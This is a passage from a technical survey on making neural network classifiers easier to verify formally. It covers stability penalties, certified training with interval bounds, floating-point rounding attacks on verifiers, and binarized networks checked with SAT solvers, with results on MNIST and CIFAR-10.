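|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 million, 0.1 | 95.0 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 97.2 |
| 0.16 million, 0.2 | 86.7 | 89.5 | 79.0 | 92.2 |
| 0.16 million, 0.3 | 35.5 | 29.4 | 7.0 | 60.1 |
| 0.17 million, 0.1 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| 0.17 million, 0.2 | 71.3 | 85.6 | 71.8 | 91.8 |
| 0.17 million, 0.3 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 3.9 | 47.4 |
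| 1.9 million, 0.1 | 87.8 | 94.5 | 86.0 | 96.6 |
| 1.9 million, 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 46.3 |
| 1.9 million, 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Clean accuracy was between 98.2% and 99.3% for every network, so the networks in the table differ mainly in how much the verifier could prove. The differences are small at radius 0.1 and large at 0.2 and 0.3. On the largest network at 0.3, behaviour consistency kept 52.5% of the neurons stable while the other methods kept almost none, but the verifier still proved nothing because the remaining unstable neurons were far too many to split.

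The stability penalty looks weaker in this comparison than it did in 2018. Xiao and colleagues reported 80.68% certified accuracy at radius 0.3 for their small network, which appears to be the middle network here, but the penalty reached only 3.9% in this comparison. The most likely reason is that the original recipe also included ℓ₁ regularisation and pruning. Behaviour consistency reached 47.4% at the same radius, which is lower than the full original recipe, although its clean accuracy was higher (98.9% against 97.33%).

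Combining the two methods helped most on the largest network. With both, the verifier proved 88.5% of the queries at a perturbation size of 0.2 and 38.9% at 0.3, and clean accuracy fell by only half a point. On the smallest network, the combination raised the share proved at 0.3 from 7.0% to 79.4%, but clean accuracy dropped from 98.9% to 95.4%. The share proved at 0.1 also fell by 4.3 points, so the combination is a poor choice for that network if only small perturbations matter.

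On CIFAR-10, the methods had very different accuracies at their default settings, so Liu and colleagues tuned them to accuracies within the same one-point band before comparing them at 2/255. Behaviour consistency had the highest proved share in every band. This test is fairer than most in this literature, where networks that are quicker to verify are often less accurate.

### Making the bounds tighter

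Two other methods leave neurons unstable and tighten their bounds. Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio (2022), in *Verification-friendly Networks*, replaced the ReLU with the parametric ReLU, which outputs z for positive z and s·z for negative z, with a slope s that training can choose. For an unstable neuron, the gap between the function and the verifier's upper line is widest at z = 0, where it equals

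(1 − s) · u·|l| / (u − l).

For l = −1 and u = 1, an ordinary ReLU (s = 0) has a gap of 0.5 and a parametric ReLU with s = 0.5 has a gap of 0.25. At s = 1 the gap disappears, but the function becomes linear. SAIL (2023), the research group behind the work, describes a regulariser that pushes the slopes towards values that reduce the gap.

Henriksen and colleagues reported that their method made verification about ten times as fast and reduced timeouts by 30% to 100%, without a loss of accuracy. Combining it with adversarial training improved certified robustness by up to 36% over adversarial training with plain ReLUs. They obtained all of these results with one verifier, which was based on symbolic intervals.

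In *T4V*, Lin, Ivanov and colleagues kept the ReLU and changed the signs of the weights. The cancellations that interval arithmetic misses occur only where positive and negative weights mix. In their example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−0.01, 0.01], the hidden values are h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = 3x₁ + 3x₂, and the output is 5h₁ − 3h₂. The output simplifies to −4(x₁ + x₂), which lies within ±0.08, but interval arithmetic gives ±0.28. Lin and colleagues proved that a chain of linear layers has no such error if all the weights within each layer have the same sign.

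The theorem implies less about robustness than it may seem to. Changing the minus sign in the example to a plus makes the interval exact, but only because the output's true range grows to match the interval's ±0.28. Non-negative weights also restrict the network, since no class score can fall when a pixel gets brighter.

The training loss therefore only encourages the property, by adding a penalty on weight size that counts negative weights nine times as heavily as positive ones. This penalty shrinks all the weights to some extent, which by itself narrows the intervals. Lin and colleagues compared their loss with training that had no weight penalty, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the weights' signs.

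They tested three fully connected MNIST networks and one convolutional CIFAR-10 network on 200 images with the Fast-and-Complete verifier. On the two-layer MNIST networks, the share of queries finished within 60 seconds rose to as much as 90%. A light penalty achieved much of the gain with little loss of accuracy, but past a certain penalty strength, accuracy and robustness collapsed. This threshold was lowest for the five-layer network when training also included an interval-based robustness loss. In that case, the usable range of penalty strengths was narrow, and outside it the results varied widely between random seeds.

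### Sparsifying a network that is already trained

All the methods so far need access to training. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, instead start with a trained network. They solve a linear program layer by layer to find sparser weights, with constraints that preserve the network's predictions, whereas pruning by magnitude doesn't check whether the predictions change.

The constraints are hard, but they cover only the images in a validation set. The new network may classify other images differently from the original, so its accuracy has to be measured again on separate data, and any proof about the original network no longer applies. Liu and colleagues also expect the optimisation to scale poorly to large networks.

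### Penalising the relaxation itself

Tsay worked on a related problem, in which an engineer trains a small network to imitate a function that is slow to evaluate, then searches for the input that minimises the network's output. The search uses the mixed-integer program described earlier, with one yes-or-no variable for each unstable neuron. Tsay proposed three penalties, each aimed at a different source of difficulty in the search.

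The bound-width penalty is the average of u − l over all neurons. The distance penalty is the average of min(|l|, u) over all neurons, with stable neurons counted as zero. It fixes the main defect of the 2018 formula, which levels off for wide intervals. A neuron with l = −5 and u = 5 has a distance penalty of 5, which falls steadily as either bound approaches zero.

The third penalty targets the relaxation gap. A solver starts by letting each yes-or-no variable take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a quick but loose bound. A neuron with l = −1, u = 1 and a weighted input of 0 should output 0, but the relaxed program allows anything up to 0.5. Tsay fixes the input at a training point, so the exact program has only one possible output. The penalty measures how far below that output the relaxed program can go. Its gradient comes from the dual variables, which measure how much the optimum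 would shift if a constraint moved. Solvers already report these variables, and solving one such linear program per training batch was enough.

The table shows the results for networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons at the weakest setting, a multiplier of 0.0001. The first three columns of figures are for the two-dimensional Ackley function, a standard test with many local minima. The last column gives the prediction error relative to training with no penalty, averaged over three test functions.

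| Penalty | Unstable neurons | Relaxation gap | Solving time (s) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125.0 | 777.85 | over 1,800 | 1.00 |
| Bound width | 99.3 | 8.54 | 470 | 0.78 |
| Distance to stability | 101.2 | 12.68 | 492 | 0.80 |
| Relaxation gap | 125.0 | 0.02 | 592 | 0.90 |
| Bound width + relaxation gap | 99.8 | 0.00 | 2.5 | 0.89 |

The networks in the second and last rows have almost the same number of unstable neurons, yet one took almost 200 times as long to solve as the other, so this count can be a badly misleading guide to solving time. The fourth row shows that a tight relaxation, at least when measured at single points, does not guarantee fast solving either, because the solver still has to branch over regions.

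Tsay's results also show that too large a penalty multiplier hurts accuracy, and that the limit depends on the task. For the same five-layer networks, raising the multiplier of the combined penalty to 0.001 cut the Ackley solving time to 0.20 seconds but raised the average error to 3.75 times the baseline. At 0.01, the error was 43 times the baseline. In the facility-planning problem, the combined penalty slightly improved the five-layer network's predictions at 0.001, but at 0.01 the prediction loss rose from about 3 to 23. The bound-width penalty was safer on this problem. At 0.01, it cut the solving time from 702 seconds to under 1 second, and the network still predicted better than the one trained with no penalty.

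Training took 1.4 to 3 times as long with the bound-width and distance penalties, and 4 to 11 times as long with those involving the relaxation gap. The largest network had only 250 hidden neurons, so training an image classifier this way could take too long to be practical.

### Whether the gains carry over to another verifier

| Method | What it mainly reduces | When it applies | Tested with |
|---|---|---|---|
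| Bias shaping, stable pruning | Splits | During training | α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB, nnenum |
| Behaviour consistency | Splits | During training or fine-tuning | α,β-CROWN |
| Parametric ReLU | Looseness | During training, with a new activation function | One symbolic-interval verifier |
| Same-sign weights | Looseness | During training | Fast-and-Complete |
| Constrained sparsification | Problem size | After training | ERAN, SafeDeep, Marabou |
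| Bound width + relaxation gap | Splits and looseness | During training | Gurobi, a general-purpose solver |

Removing unstable neurons should help any verifier that splits on them, and Xu and colleagues provide the best evidence that it does. As stability rose, α,β-CROWN and nnenum solved more queries, and MN-BaB solved the same queries faster, though the gains varied widely. All three verifiers ran on a single processor core, and the speedup may be smaller on a graphics processor, where α,β-CROWN normally runs.

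Gains from tighter bounds probably depend more on the verifier. Same-sign weights remove an error of interval arithmetic that linear bounds already avoid in part, so they help a verifier built on linear bounds less. Parametric ReLUs help only if the verifier supports them. Tsay's relaxation gap is defined for one encoding of the ReLU with interval bounds, and Tsay leaves penalties for other encodings to future work.

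## Training on a computed worst-case bound

The stability penalty and its successors add a term to a loss computed on individual images. Certified training replaces that loss with an upper bound on the loss over all allowed inputs, so training lowers the same kind of bound that a verifier later computes. On MNIST at radius 0.3, Xiao and colleagues had left 19.32% of test images misclassified or not proved robust. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reduced that share to 8.05% with a much larger network.

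### The min-max objective and the verified loss

Robust training looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x′), y) ]

where y is the true class of x and L is the cross-entropy loss, ln(1 + Σ exp(f_j − f_y)), summed over the wrong classes j. Solving the inner maximisation exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training replaces it with the loss at an attacked image x_adv, which can only underestimate the maximum. Certified training uses an overestimate, the verified loss:

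L_ver = ln(1 + Σ exp(−m_j))

Here m_j is a lower bound on f_y − f_j, the lead of the true class over class j, that holds for every allowed input. The loss rises whenever a lead shrinks, so no allowed input can have a loss above L_ver. If L_ver is below ln 2 (about 0.69), every m_j is positive, so the network is provably robust at that training image.

Most methods compute m_j with interval bound propagation (IBP). For a linear layer, it is fastest to store each interval as a centre μ and a radius r:

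μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This gives the same intervals as the formula with W⁺ and W⁻ but needs two matrix multiplications instead of four. For a ReLU, the method applies max(z, 0) to the lower and upper bounds separately.

Take an image with two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, a radius of 0.1, and two hidden neurons:

- The first has the weighted input 2x₁ − x₂. Its centre is 0.8 and its radius is 2 · 0.1 + 1 · 0.1 = 0.3, so it lies in [0.5, 1.1]. The ReLU changes nothing.
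- The second has the weighted input −x₁ + x₂ + 0.1. Its centre is −0.1 and its radius is 0.2, so it lies in [−0.3, 0.1]. The ReLU turns this into [0, 0.1].

Suppose the two outputs are h₁ and h₂, the true class scores 2h₁ − h₂, and the other class scores h₁ + h₂. The scores lie in [0.9, 2.2] and [0.5, 1.2], so bounding them separately guarantees only that the true class's lead is at least 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3. The verified loss is 0.85, and the bound doesn't prove robustness. But this calculation sets h₁ to 0.5 in one score and 1.1 in the other, although it can't be both at once. Gowal and colleagues subtract the scores before bounding them. The lead is then h₁ − 2h₂, which is at least 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The verified loss falls to 0.55, and the bound proves robustness. The loss at the unaltered image is 0.37.

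### How the methods weight accuracy against the bound

Gowal and colleagues train on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the verified loss:

κ · L(f(x), y) + (1 − κ) · L_ver

Training starts with κ = 1 and a radius of zero, then gradually lowers κ to 0.5 and raises the radius to its target. The paper's experiments showed that the radius had to be raised gradually. On a small MNIST network, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 3.5 seconds with this method, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and 2 minutes for an earlier certified method based on linear bounds.

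Interval bounds are very loose at the start of training, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, reported that training on them alone often diverges. Their method, CROWN-IBP, keeps the loss above but computes the leads from two sets of bounds:

m = (1 − β) · m_IBP + β · m_CROWN-IBP

The second set comes from the linear bounds of CROWN, the method that α-CROWN later extended. Full CROWN works backwards through the network from every neuron, which is too slow for training large networks. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and works backwards only from the final scores, so the backward pass takes about as much computation as one ordinary pass per class. Zhang and colleagues usually lower β from 1 to 0 during training, so that the tight bounds stabilize early training and only the plain intervals are used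 by the end.

Both methods bound the loss over the whole perturbation set. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) introduced SABR, which bounds the loss over a small box inside that set. An attack first finds an input x_adv with a high loss. SABR then moves this point inwards just far enough for a box of radius λε around it to fit inside the perturbation set, and computes L_ver on that box. In the two-pixel example, the worst input is (0.5, 0.5). With λ = 0.1, the box has radius 0.01 and its centre moves to (0.51, 0.49).

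Small boxes help because interval errors grow quickly. Müller and colleagues found that most linear layers multiply the radius of a box by 10 to 100. They also proved that, when more neurons are inactive than active, the average size of the box leaving a ReLU layer grows more than proportionally with the size of the box entering it. Shrinking the box therefore reduces the error more than proportionally. But the SABR loss is no longer an upper bound over the full set, so a low training loss doesn't prove robustness at ε, and a verifier has to prove it after training.

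De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, showed that a simpler mixture works about as well. Their MTL-IBP loss is

(1 − α) · L(f(x_adv), y) + α · L_ver

with L_ver computed on the full set. It differs from the 2018 loss mainly in using an attacked image instead of the unaltered one, and in keeping the weight constant.

| Method | Parameter | At 0 | At 1 | Values used |
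|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | κ | Verified loss only | Ordinary loss only | 1, falling to 0.5 |
| CROWN-IBP | β (and κ) | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | 1, falling to 0; kept at 1 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 |
| SABR | λ | Adversarial training | IBP | 0.05 for one CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 |
| MTL-IBP | α | Adversarial training | IBP | 0.001 to 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255; about 0.5 at 8/255 |

The symbols vary between papers. De Palma and colleagues multiply the verified loss by κ, the reverse of the 2018 convention, and some later papers write τ for SABR's λ.

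De Palma and colleagues found that the networks with the best balance of ordinary and worst-case loss had often trained on a poor approximation of the worst-case loss. Researchers had assumed that a closer approximation would produce a better network. The study estimated the worst-case loss on held-out CIFAR-10 images by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per wrong class. The poor approximations were too high at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and too low at 8/255. After tuning, SABR and MTL-IBP gave similar results. Being able to choose a point between adversarial training and IBP seems to matter more than the formula.

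Methods from 2025 and 2026 still rely on intervals. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as the core of all recent leading methods. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) extends certified training to variational autoencoders, which compress data and reconstruct it. In a preliminary CIFAR-10 test at 8/255, replacing the full box with a SABR box of one tenth the radius lowered the error on unaltered inputs from 0.0062 to 0.0054, but the certified error only from 0.0153 to 0.0151.

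In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched automatically for good settings of the existing methods. They found that many published settings were poorly tuned and that recent progress was smaller than the papers had suggested, especially at large perturbation radii. SABR generally did best when clean accuracy was the priority, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy was.

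### Why looser bounds can train better networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that training with tighter bounds produced worse networks, even though tighter bounds prove more about a fixed network. They trained the same convolutional MNIST network with five kinds of bound at radius 0.3 and certified each network with the bound used to train it. The table measures tightness as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius for an ordinary network.

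| Bound | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals only at unstable neurons) | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, with β = 1 throughout | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (parallel lines around each ReLU) | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% |

Jovanović and colleagues proved that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter bound could never give lower certified accuracy. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP but gave lower certified accuracy, so gradient descent must be finding worse weights with hBox. They proposed two reasons for this.

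Some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. For an unstable neuron with input z, CROWN bounds the output from below by 0 if the interval for z extends at least as far below zero as above it, and by z otherwise. Consider the output max(x + w, 0) + 1 for x in [−1, 1], with one trainable weight w. Its true minimum is 1 for every w up to 1, and CROWN gives 1 for w between −1 and 0. When w rises just above 0, CROWN switches to the lower bound z, and its bound on the output drops from 1 to w, which is almost 0. The gradient on either side does not reflect the jump.

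The other is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If training shifts the first layer's weights by δ along a fixed direction, each IBP bound is a piecewise linear function of δ, while a CROWN or DeepZ bound is a ratio of polynomials in δ. For three linear layers of width 100, a formula derived by Jovanović and colleagues allows these polynomials a degree of up to 60,000. A function this complicated can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

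These two properties explain IBP's success better than they explain how the other bounds rank. CROWN-IBP bounds have neither property but still beat DeepZ, which is continuous but lacks the other property. On one fully connected network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, CROWN-IBP slightly outperformed IBP (41.1% against 40.4%). None of the repaired versions of the other bounds outperformed IBP, because changes that removed the jumps often made the bounds looser.

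In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) give better evidence that optimisation is to blame. They averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes jumps and flattens minor local minima. They also certified every network with the same complete verifier, so the comparison did not depend on the training bound. With a smoothing method that needs no gradients, CROWN bounds beat interval bounds in all four settings tested. Ordinary IBP training still did better at the larger radii, with 77.23% against 74.28% on MNIST at 0.3, perhaps because large radii need the stronger regularisation that loose bounds provide.

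A version that needs less computation averages the gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the weights. On a CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million parameters at 2/255, it reached 59.34% certified accuracy, compared with 56.36% for MTL-IBP. But CROWN bounds took too much computation for the 17-million-parameter network that most papers use, on which MTL-IBP reached 63.24%.

Some obstacles would remain even with better optimisation. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that bounds treating each neuron separately cannot be exact for some simple classes of functions of several inputs, whatever ReLU network computes them. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) shows that bounding the neurons of a layer jointly can avoid this limit if one first rewrites the network in a suitable form. These joint bounds take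 a lot of computation, and training with them remains mostly a proposal.

### What certified training does to the weights

IBP works because training changes the network until the loose bounds become tight. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measured tightness as the width of the smallest box containing the true outputs divided by the width of the IBP box. The ratio is 1 when IBP is exact. They estimated ratios of 0.001 after adversarial training, 0.182 after SABR and 0.803 after IBP, using very small input boxes on CIFAR-10 networks trained at 2/255.

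For two linear layers without a ReLU between them, Mao and colleagues proved that the ratio is 1 exactly when all paths from a given input to a given output contribute with the same sign. Lin and colleagues' same-sign weights meet this condition, but weights of mixed sign can too. In the two-pixel example, x₁ contributes +2 to the lead through each hidden neuron, while x₂ contributes −1 through one and −2 through the other. Neither pixel's contributions cancel, so the bound of 0.3 is exact, and the input (0.5, 0.5) attains it.

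This condition severely restricts the network. If the product of the two layers is a 100 × 100 matrix and no weight is zero, the signs of only 199 of its 10,000 entries can vary freely. Exact bounds are an extreme case, but they show why tighter interval bounds tend to come with lower clean accuracy.

Certified training also leaves few unstable neurons to split. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues found that 1.18% of neurons were unstable after IBP training, 3.67% after SABR and 65.5% after adversarial training. They counted using interval bounds, which probably inflates the figure for adversarial training most. IBP also switches off more neurons. On unaltered images, 26% were active after IBP training, compared with 36% to 37% after the other two methods.

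A complete verifier adds little when the bounds are already tight and few splits are needed. On Gowal and colleagues' MNIST network at perturbation radius 0.3, interval bounds alone left 8.21% of images misclassified or not proved robust, and a mixed-integer solver reduced this only to 8.05%. The solver helped more on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the share fell from 55.88% to 49.98%.

A verifier that is usually tighter can still do worse on such a network. Zhang and colleagues checked an IBP-trained MNIST network at 0.3 and found 10.68% of images misclassified or unproved with intervals, but 65.26% with CROWN. The one-weight example shows a similar gap just above w = 0, where interval arithmetic gives the exact minimum of 1 while CROWN gives almost 0. It therefore makes sense to compute both bounds and keep the better one before starting branch and bound, as De Palma and colleagues do.

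Networks trained with SABR or MTL-IBP depend more on branch and bound. As Müller and colleagues reduced λ, the share of images that intervals could certify fell quickly. The share certified by branch and bound rose at first, because the networks became more accurate, and then fell once too many queries became hard.

### Common failures

Training can collapse in the first few epochs. For two linear layers with random weights and 500 neurons between them, Mao and colleagues calculated a tightness of about 0.056, and tightness falls exponentially with depth. Their formula implies that for six such layers the IBP box is on average more than 5,000 times too wide. The verified loss is then enormous and carries little information about the images. The standard remedy is to raise the radius slowly. A few epochs of ordinary training beforehand can also help, as can CROWN-IBP's tighter early bounds.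 According to De Palma and colleagues, Shi and colleagues (2021) greatly shortened training with special initialisation, regularisation and batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer.

Over-regularisation is harder to notice because the loss falls smoothly while the network becomes too simple. Clean accuracy drops first, but certified accuracy can drop too. On a small CIFAR-10 network, Mao and colleagues found that the regularisation needed for tight intervals reduced certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255) and improved it only from 0.01 upwards. Lowering λ or α weakens the regularisation. Extra width also helps, but extra depth may not. With IBP at 2/255, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers. Widening the seven-layer network up to 16-fold kept raising that accuracy, but by less each time.

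The guarantee also covers only the perturbation set that the verifier checked. Suppose a verifier proves a network robust on a 28 × 28 image when each pixel may change by up to 0.1. The proof also covers every change with a Euclidean length of at most 0.1, but not changing a single pixel by 0.2 or rotating the image slightly. IBP can handle other norms if the first layer converts the perturbation set into intervals, but covering changes outside the original set requires a new proof and usually new training. Gowal and colleagues found that training at a somewhat larger radius than the one they tested produced robust networks that generalised better. *Position* (2025), a critique of equating certified robustness with security, adds that until recently these bounds worked for only a narrow range of architectures.

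## Building networks from bits and logic gates

Verifiers usually assume that networks compute with exact real numbers, but networks run in rounded arithmetic, and certified training does not remove this mismatch. A network built from bits can avoid rounding in its hidden layers. Verifying it also becomes a problem of pure logic, which allows other ways of solving it.

### How rounding can break a proof

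When a computer rounds as it adds, the result depends on the precision and the order of the terms. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Software libraries add a layer's terms in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different scores on different machines.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these differences to defeat a complete verifier. They trained Xiao and colleagues' small network with the stability penalty and checked it with Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier. Their attack has three steps:

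1. Darken a test image until the verifier only just proves it robust, so that darkening it by a further 0.0000001 of its brightness makes the proof fail.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed input at which the true class has the smallest lead.
3. Change small patches of that input at random by up to 0.0000002 per pixel, staying within the radius, until the running network misclassifies it.

They tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images with five implementations of convolution from a standard library. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases and at least once on every implementation. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but makes larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the successes.

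Jia and Rinard chose these darkened images to lie at the edge of robustness, so the success rate is weak evidence of how often an ordinary certificate is wrong. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) is more worrying, because it reports attacks on unaltered test images that stay inside the certified radius. Loose bounds offer some protection because they leave a margin. The incomplete verifier CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could still fool CROWN by choosing the network's weights themselves, so anyone who relies on a certificate when accepting a network from an untrusted supplier is at risk.

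A verifier could instead reason about the program that actually runs. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and its 2026 version gave 114, both without any wrong ones.

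Whole networks were much harder than single layers. On 331 queries about six networks from the neural network verification competition, CBMC answered 80 correctly and the other seven tools answered none. Some researchers are working on narrower versions of the problem. For example, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) concerns certificates based on a network's sensitivity. General software verifiers cannot yet verify networks of useful size.

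### A neuron that counts

In a binarized neural network, every weight is +1 or −1, or 0 in sparse versions, and every activation takes one of two values. Consider a neuron with inputs a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and weights +1, −1 and +1. Suppose its output y is 1 when

a − b + c ≥ 0.5

and 0 otherwise. Write ¬b ("not b") for 1 − b. The condition becomes a + ¬b + c ≥ 1.5, and since the left side is a whole number, y is 1 exactly when at least 2 of the literals a, ¬b and c are true. A literal is a variable or its negation. Any binarized neuron reduces to a counting constraint of this form, because batch normalization only shifts the threshold or reverses the inequality. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, used this idea in the first exact Boolean encoding of a deep network.

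Adding small whole numbers gives the same total in any order and on any hardware. A proof about the constraints therefore holds for the running network, as long as the deployed program uses the same whole-number thresholds as the formula.

A SAT solver is a program for problems like 3-SAT. Each clause is a set of literals, at least one of which must be true. The example neuron needs six clauses. Three make y true if a given pair of the literals is true, and three make y false if a given pair is false. The verifier adds clauses that require the input to be allowed and a wrong class to win, so any solution is a counterexample.

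The solver guesses the value of one variable, works out what follows, and repeats this until it finds a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it adds a clause that rules out the combination of guesses responsible. In the example, if y is true and a is false, then ¬b and c must both be true, but if y is unknown, a being false implies nothing yet.

*In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) identified two main reasons why binarized networks are slow to verify. First, a neuron's output is often unknown during the search, so the solver has to guess many variables before it reaches a contradiction. Second, the weights are dense, and a standard encoding of a neuron with n non-zero weights and a threshold of b needs on the order of n·b extra variables and clauses.

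Narodytska and colleagues trained binarized networks to have fewer nonzero weights. A binarized network keeps a real-valued copy of each weight for gradient descent, and they set the binary weight to zero wherever the real value was below a threshold. Together with their other changes to training, this made verification more than 10 to 20 times as fast as in earlier work. They designed the changes to preserve accuracy.

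### Spreading the zeros evenly

Jia and Rinard's *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) describes a verification system called EEV. Its solver keeps a running count of the true and false literals for each neuron instead of expanding the neuron into clauses. The rest of the system is a method for training networks that suit SAT solvers.

They found that the threshold method set too few weights to zero in the convolutional layers. In a small MNIST network with 81% zero weights overall, the first two layers, which are convolutional, had only 16% and 40%. A convolutional layer reuses the same weights at every position in the image, so each non-zero weight there adds terms to many constraints.

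EEV gives each weight W a second trainable number M, which acts as a mask. The network uses the sign of W if M is at least zero, and 0 otherwise, so the sign and the decision to keep the weight no longer depend on the same number. All masks start positive, and training slowly shrinks them, so the network drops a weight unless the classification loss keeps its mask positive.

With masks, the same network had 84% zeros overall and at least 83% in every layer. The mean solving time over 40 images fell from 756 seconds to 0.002, while clean accuracy fell only from 97.59% to 97.35%. Most of the 756 seconds came from the 15% of queries that reached the one-hour limit. The median time fell from 4.3 seconds to 0.002, about a 2,000-fold speedup. On CIFAR-10, where the threshold method had produced a network that was easier to verify, the mean fell from 0.267 seconds to 0.003.

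### Lowering the thresholds

Masks alone did not help on a larger MNIST network. About 70% of its queries ran out of time with either method, because the counting thresholds averaged well over 100. Jia and Rinard therefore added a penalty to the loss for every neuron:

η · max(b − 5, 0)

where b is the neuron's counting threshold and η sets the strength. A low threshold needs fewer clauses, and it also lets the solver settle a neuron sooner. If a neuron fires when at least 3 of 200 literals are true, three true literals decide its output, whereas a threshold of 100 would need 100 true ones or 101 false ones. Low thresholds thus help in much the same way as stable neurons do in a ReLU network.

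The table shows the effect on the larger networks, which Jia and Rinard trained on attacked images. Solving times are means over 40 images, with a limit of one hour per image.

| Data, radius and η | Mean threshold | Solving time (s) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3, no penalty | 148.3 | 2,443 | 98.88% | 89.23% | Not measured |
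| MNIST, 0.3, 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.009 | 96.97% | 87.82% | 69.04% |
| MNIST, 0.3, 0.0005 | 2.7 | 0.005 | 96.26% | 87.82% | 72.48% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, no penalty | 123.8 | 206 | 53.91% | 15.32% | Not measured |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, 0.00001 | 3.1 | 0.010 | 40.80% | 27.06% | 19.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, 0.0005 | 2.1 | 0.009 | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% |

At the strongest setting, clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points on MNIST and by 18.7 points on CIFAR-10. Faster verification accounts for only part of the CIFAR-10 loss, since the network also became more robust, with its accuracy under attack rising from 15% to 25%. But the strongest setting was hard to justify on CIFAR-10. The weakest penalty already cut the solving time to 0.010 seconds, and the strongest lowered clean accuracy by a further 5.6 points while raising certified accuracy by only 0.8 points.

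The training changes mattered at least as much as EEV's special solver. On the MNIST network trained with the strongest penalty, three existing solvers averaged between 0.09 and 0.53 seconds per image, compared with 0.005 seconds for EEV's. Without the penalty, even EEV's solver timed out on 65% of the images.

Binarized networks are also harder to train against attacks, because the sign function has no useful gradient. Training usually uses the gradient of a smoother function instead. With one common substitute, a CIFAR-10 network classified 22.8% of the images correctly under attack, but the verifier found that it was robust on only 11.1%, so about half of the images that survived the attack were still vulnerable. Jia and Rinard switched to a tanh function and adjusted its steepness to make the attack as strong as possible. They also trained on counterexamples from the verifier in the last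 ten epochs. These changes raised certified accuracy to 22.55% and accuracy under attack to 26.41%.

### How accurate the binarized networks are

Jia and Rinard report that EEV's certified accuracy is "comparable" in most cases to that of real-valued networks. They compare it with Xiao and colleagues' 2018 results on networks with the same two architectures. Each cell gives certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

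| Data and radius | Binarized, small | Binarized, large | ReLU, small | ReLU, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 89.29% (97.44%) | 91.68% (97.46%) | 94.33% (98.68%) | 95.6% (98.95%) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 66.42% (94.31%) | 77.59% (96.36%) | 80.68% (97.33%) | 59.6% (97.54%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 26.13% (46.58%) | 30.49% (47.35%) | 45.93% (61.12%) | 41.4% (61.41%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 18.93% (37.75%) | 22.55% (35.00%) | 20.27% (40.45%) | 19.8% (42.81%) |

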